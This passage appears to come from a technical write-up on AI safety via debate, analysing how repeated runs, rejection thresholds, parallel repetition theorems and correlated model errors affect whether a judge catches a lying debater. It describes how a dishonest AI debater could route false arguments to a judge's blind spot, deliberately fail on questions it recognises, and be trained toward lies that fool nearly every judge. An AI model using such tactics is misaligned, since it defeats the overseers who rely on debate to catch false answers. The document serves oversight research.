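| 1 | 10% | 11.8% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 4.7% | 10.8% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 2.03% | 12.6% |
| 101 | less than 10⁻²³ | 2% | 16.3% |

A developer would notice the situation in the last column, because the runs would split about 60–40 on the hard questions, and could decline to give a verdict on those. The 2% of questions that always fail are harder to notice because every run gives the same verdict, just as on easy questions. The developer can't identify them without an answer key, however many times the debates are repeated. If a developer tests 300 questions with known answers and none of them fails in every run, s is below 1% with 95% confidence, but only for questions like those 300.

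### When one exposed lie is enough

In the sampling protocol of Li and colleagues, an honest Alice who has a stable argument and knows every answer wins every run, so a single loss is enough to reject her answer. A wrong answer loses each run with probability at least ρ^(−d), where d is the number of levels. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this minimum is 1/64, and at that rate a majority vote over repeated runs would nearly always accept the wrong answer. If a single loss leads to rejection, the wrong answer survives n runs with probability at most (63/64)ⁿ, which falls below 1% at 293 runs. Guaranteeing the same 99% chance of rejection takes about 4,700 runs at five levels and 4.8 million at ten.

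In these runs, a program draws Bob's choices independently each time, so Alice can't arrange to escape in every run, even if she remembers the earlier ones. Repetition doesn't give the same assurance when a trained Bob has to find the flaw himself. If he gives the decisive refutation in one debate in a million, he has a 0.03% chance of giving it at least once in 293 runs, and he would need about 690,000 runs for a 50% chance.

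The rule can reject an honest answer because of a single mistake. Suppose an honest Alice loses one run in 1,000 because she or the judge slips. She wins all 293 runs with probability 0.999²⁹³, or about 75%, so the developer would reject about a quarter of the right answers. With more runs, the developer would catch more liars but also reject more honest answers.

The developer can solve this by allowing a few losses. On average, over 640 runs, an honest Alice loses 0.64 and a lying Alice loses at least 10. If the developer rejects an answer at the fourth loss, an honest answer passes 99.6% of the time and a lie at most 1%. This takes a little over twice as many runs as the stricter rule.

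Rewarding Alice for the result of the whole batch would also let training tolerate more slack, though each reward would require 640 debates. When the reward comes from a single run, the payoff gap Δ is 1/64 and the honest loss c is 0.001, so the general inequality limits the error rate to 6.4% even with no slack. If Alice instead gets 1 when her answer passes the batch of 640 and 0 when it fails, Δ is about 0.99 and c is about 0.004, and the error rate stays below 5% with slack of up to 0.023.

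A threshold works only if liars lose more often than honest players. At five levels, the protocol guarantees that a liar loses one run in 1,024, slightly less often than the honest Alice who slips once in 1,000 runs. No threshold can separate them. If random slips hit liars just as often, a liar would lose about 0.2% of runs, and roughly 33,000 runs would be enough to tell the two apart. But a liar has some freedom to choose sub-claims on which slips are unlikely.

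Slips can also cluster on particular questions. Suppose Alice loses one run in 1,000 on average, but all her losses come from 1% of questions, on which she loses one run in ten. On those questions she loses about 64 of the 640 runs and almost certainly fails, even though her answers are right.

### What complexity theory proves about repetition

Debates can be repeated one after another or in parallel. When they run one after another, the judge starts each run afresh. If a false claim passes each run with probability at most b, whatever happened earlier, it passes all k runs with probability at most bᵏ. *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* notes that errors also become exponentially small with two opposed provers when the game is repeated in succession and decided by majority vote. Parallel runs save time, but they let a player base its moves in one run on what is happening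 in another.

A single prover gains nothing by coordinating its answers across parallel runs. Oded Goldreich (2023), in *On parallel repetition of interactive proof systems*, sets out the proof for a verifier who accepts only if all k runs succeed. He works backward through the tree of possible exchanges. Where the prover moves, its best chance of passing all the runs is the product of its best chances in each. Where the verifier moves, it chooses its messages independently in each run, so the average chances multiply too. The prover's best chance of passing all k runs is therefore exactly bᵏ, where b is its best chance of passing one.

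For majority votes, Goldreich proves a looser limit, which guarantees an error of at most about 3% for 11 parallel runs that each have a 10% error. He conjectures that the prover can do no better than play each run separately. *Parallel Repetition of Prover-Verifier Quantum Interactions* (2012) states such a result for any threshold on the number of successes. Working back from the ends of the tree also proves it for ordinary computers, because the chance of at least t successes increases linearly with the chance of success in any one run. Eleven parallel runs therefore reach the same 0.03% error as 11 runs in succession.

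The single-prover result still applies to debate, which has two players, if Bob plays a good strategy separately in each run, because he and the judge then act as one fixed verifier for Alice. Likewise, it applies to any Bob if an honest Alice plays a good strategy separately in each run. *Quantum Strategies and Local Operations* (2010) proves the resulting trade-off for games between competing quantum provers decided by unanimous vote. The chance that the wrong side wins all k runs falls to bᵏ, but the chance that the right side loses at least one rises to at most k times its chance of losing a single run. For the 293 runs above, that upper limit is 29.3%, and the actual chance is 25%.

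This argument requires a Bob whose strategy works against every Alice on the question being debated. The sampling protocol provides such a Bob, but the prover-estimator theorem doesn't, so its Bob could be wrong about the same question in every run.

Parallel runs are less reliable when a protocol is secure only against provers with limited computing power, like the cryptographic protocols of Chen and colleagues. *A Parallel Repetition Theorem for Any Interactive Argument* cites an example, by Bellare and colleagues, where running such a protocol in parallel does not reduce the error at all. The paper shows that a small change to any such protocol makes the error fall as the number of parallel runs grows: the verifier halts the exchange with probability 1/(2m) at the start of each round, where m is the number of rounds. Running the protocol in succession also avoids the problem.

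Parallel repetition can also fail to reduce cooperating players' chance of winning. Suppose a referee sends each of two partners a private random bit. Without communicating, both must name the same partner and the bit that partner received. They win at most half the time, since one of them has to guess the other's bit. If two copies of the game run at once, they can still win both half the time, rather than the quarter we would expect. They agree to name the first partner in game one and the second partner in game two, and to assume that the first partner's bit in game one equals the second partner's bit in game two. Each partner knows one of these two bits and gives it as the answer in both games. They win both games if the bits are equal, which happens half the time, and lose both otherwise.

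Raz's parallel repetition theorem limits how far this trick can go. As *A Tight Parallel Repetition Theorem for Partially Simulatable Interactive Arguments* (2021) explains, if two partners win a single game with probability 1 − ε, they win n parallel copies with probability at most

(1 − ε)^(κn/a),

where a is the length of their answers and κ depends on a power of ε. The error still falls exponentially, but long answers slow it down. If answers are 1,000 times longer, this bound requires 1,000 times as many runs.

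Raz's theorem is about players who cooperate, so it does not describe an ordinary debate, where Alice and Bob are opponents. It is closer to cross-examination, where the opponent and its earlier copy try to give consistent answers. Even there its use is limited because, according to *Quantum Proofs* (2016), it covers only two players and a single round, and the effect of parallel repetition on larger games is not well understood.

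Feige and Kilian (1997) studied games in which two opposed players exchange private messages with a referee. *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* summarises their results. If each player has one turn and both move at the same time, these games can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE. With polynomially many turns, they can settle everything solvable in exponential time, a class that most researchers believe is larger. If it is larger, a referee can't generally compress a long private exchange into one round, although running many whole debates in parallel is safe under the conditions above. The result doesn't give an error rate for repeated debates, and it concerns private messages, whereas ordinary debaters see each other's messages. In *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, Feigenbaum (1998) explains that the PSPACE result for public debates survives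 many changes to the rules, but no such result for private games is known to be as robust.

The positive results all assume a limit on how often a run fails on the particular question under debate, but training provides at best a limit on the debaters' average error across questions.

### Why runs fail together

Two runs of the same model randomly sample different words but use the same weights, so Bob will probably miss the same flaws in both. A debater that deliberately fails on questions it recognises will recognise them every time, and its copies can behave alike without communicating.

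The judge can make the runs fail together even when Bob's choices are independent. Suppose the judge always accepts a certain false claim. If Alice can build her argument so that all of its false branches end in that claim, the sampling Bob will often lead the debate there, and the judge will rule in her favour each time, so the 293 runs provide no protection.

Models from different companies also share errors, probably in part because they train on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong. On a set of questions with three wrong options each, random choices would agree a third of the time, but models agreed substantially more often. Two related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. In a larger comparison of 349 models, sharing a developer was associated with about 7 percentage points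 more agreement, and sharing an architecture with about 8 points more. More accurate models also had more errors in common, so the problem may grow as models improve.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested voting. When models answered a question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 independent models were each right 80% of the time, their majority would be right 99.6% of the time. At least one of the 15 models had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the others often outvoted it.

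Language models also make correlated errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If n forecasts have equally large errors with a pairwise correlation of r, averaging them multiplies the error variance by r + (1 − r)/n. With r = 0.77, averaging three models removes 15% of the variance, and no number of similar models could remove more than 23%. With r = 0.2, which is typical of human forecasters, averaging three forecasts removes 53%.

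These studies measured direct answers, not debates. A debate has more random steps, so repeated debates might vary more than repeated answers. But training could also make the errors in repeated debates more alike. If Alice's reward depends on a majority of runs or judges, she gets nothing for a lie that fools only a few of them. Training would then reinforce only the lies that work nearly every time.

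### Different models, arguments and judges

Mixing models is the most obvious way to reduce shared failures, and some mixtures are much better than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), each model answered hard science questions five times, and the researchers compared every answer from one model with every answer from another. They scored each pair of models by how often both gave the same wrong answer, relative to how often they erred. The score ranged from 0.021 to 0.465 across the paper's four illustrative pairs.

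A developer could choose models with a low score, but even a moderate overlap limits how much voting can reduce error. Suppose three models each have blind spots covering 2% of questions. If the blind spots are independent, the majority fails on about 0.12% of questions. If half of each model's blind spots are shared by all three, the majority fails on about 1%.

Different models may be more useful as Bobs than as voters. A majority vote ignores a lone model that has the right answer, but a lone Bob who sees the flaw can decide a debate in which one exposed lie is enough to lose. On the Colombian law questions, a panel of Bobs drawn from the 15 models would nearly always have included one that knew the right answer. That Bob would still have to convince the judge, which Kenton and colleagues found much harder to train than recognising errors. A panel also exposes honest answers to more false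 accusations. If each of 15 Bobs has an independent 1% chance of persuading the judge to reject a right answer, the answer survives all 15 only 86% of the time. Using very different models as Bobs also goes against Irving's advice to keep Alice and Bob similar.

Varying the argument between runs could help against errors tied to a particular step. The developer might ask Alice to defend her answer with a different argument each time, or ask a new copy of the model to split the claim without seeing earlier attempts. If Bob overlooks a flaw in one argument, he may notice a flaw in another. But an honest Alice then needs several stable arguments, and for some claims she may not have even one. A dishonest Alice can offer arguments that look different but all depend on the same false assumption.

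The developer can't know whether new routes or new runs add anything without a way to recognise independent evidence, which is still an open problem. AISI expects the solution to vary by subject, and asks researchers to start with fields such as engineering, mathematics and scientific research. The right notion of independence may also differ between experimental results and conceptual arguments. AISI also asks which form of independence the proofs for methods like debate need, and whether a weaker one would be enough.

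AISI also asks whether debate itself could settle questions about independence. For example, Bob might point out that two of Alice's studies used the same patients, which a judge could easily check. Overlaps in what two models learned would be much harder to demonstrate. If neither the debaters nor the judge can see a shared blind spot, a debate about whether it exists is likely to fail for the same reason as the original debates.

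Adding judges doesn't remove the biases that AISI says people share. The low correlations among human forecasters don't contradict this, because nobody wrote the forecasting questions to exploit shared mistakes, whereas Alice's training rewards her for finding them. A panel of people and AI models might share fewer mistakes than a panel of either alone. The developer could test this on debates with known answers, but should use arguments from debaters trained against that panel, since ordinary arguments would make its errors look more independent than they are.
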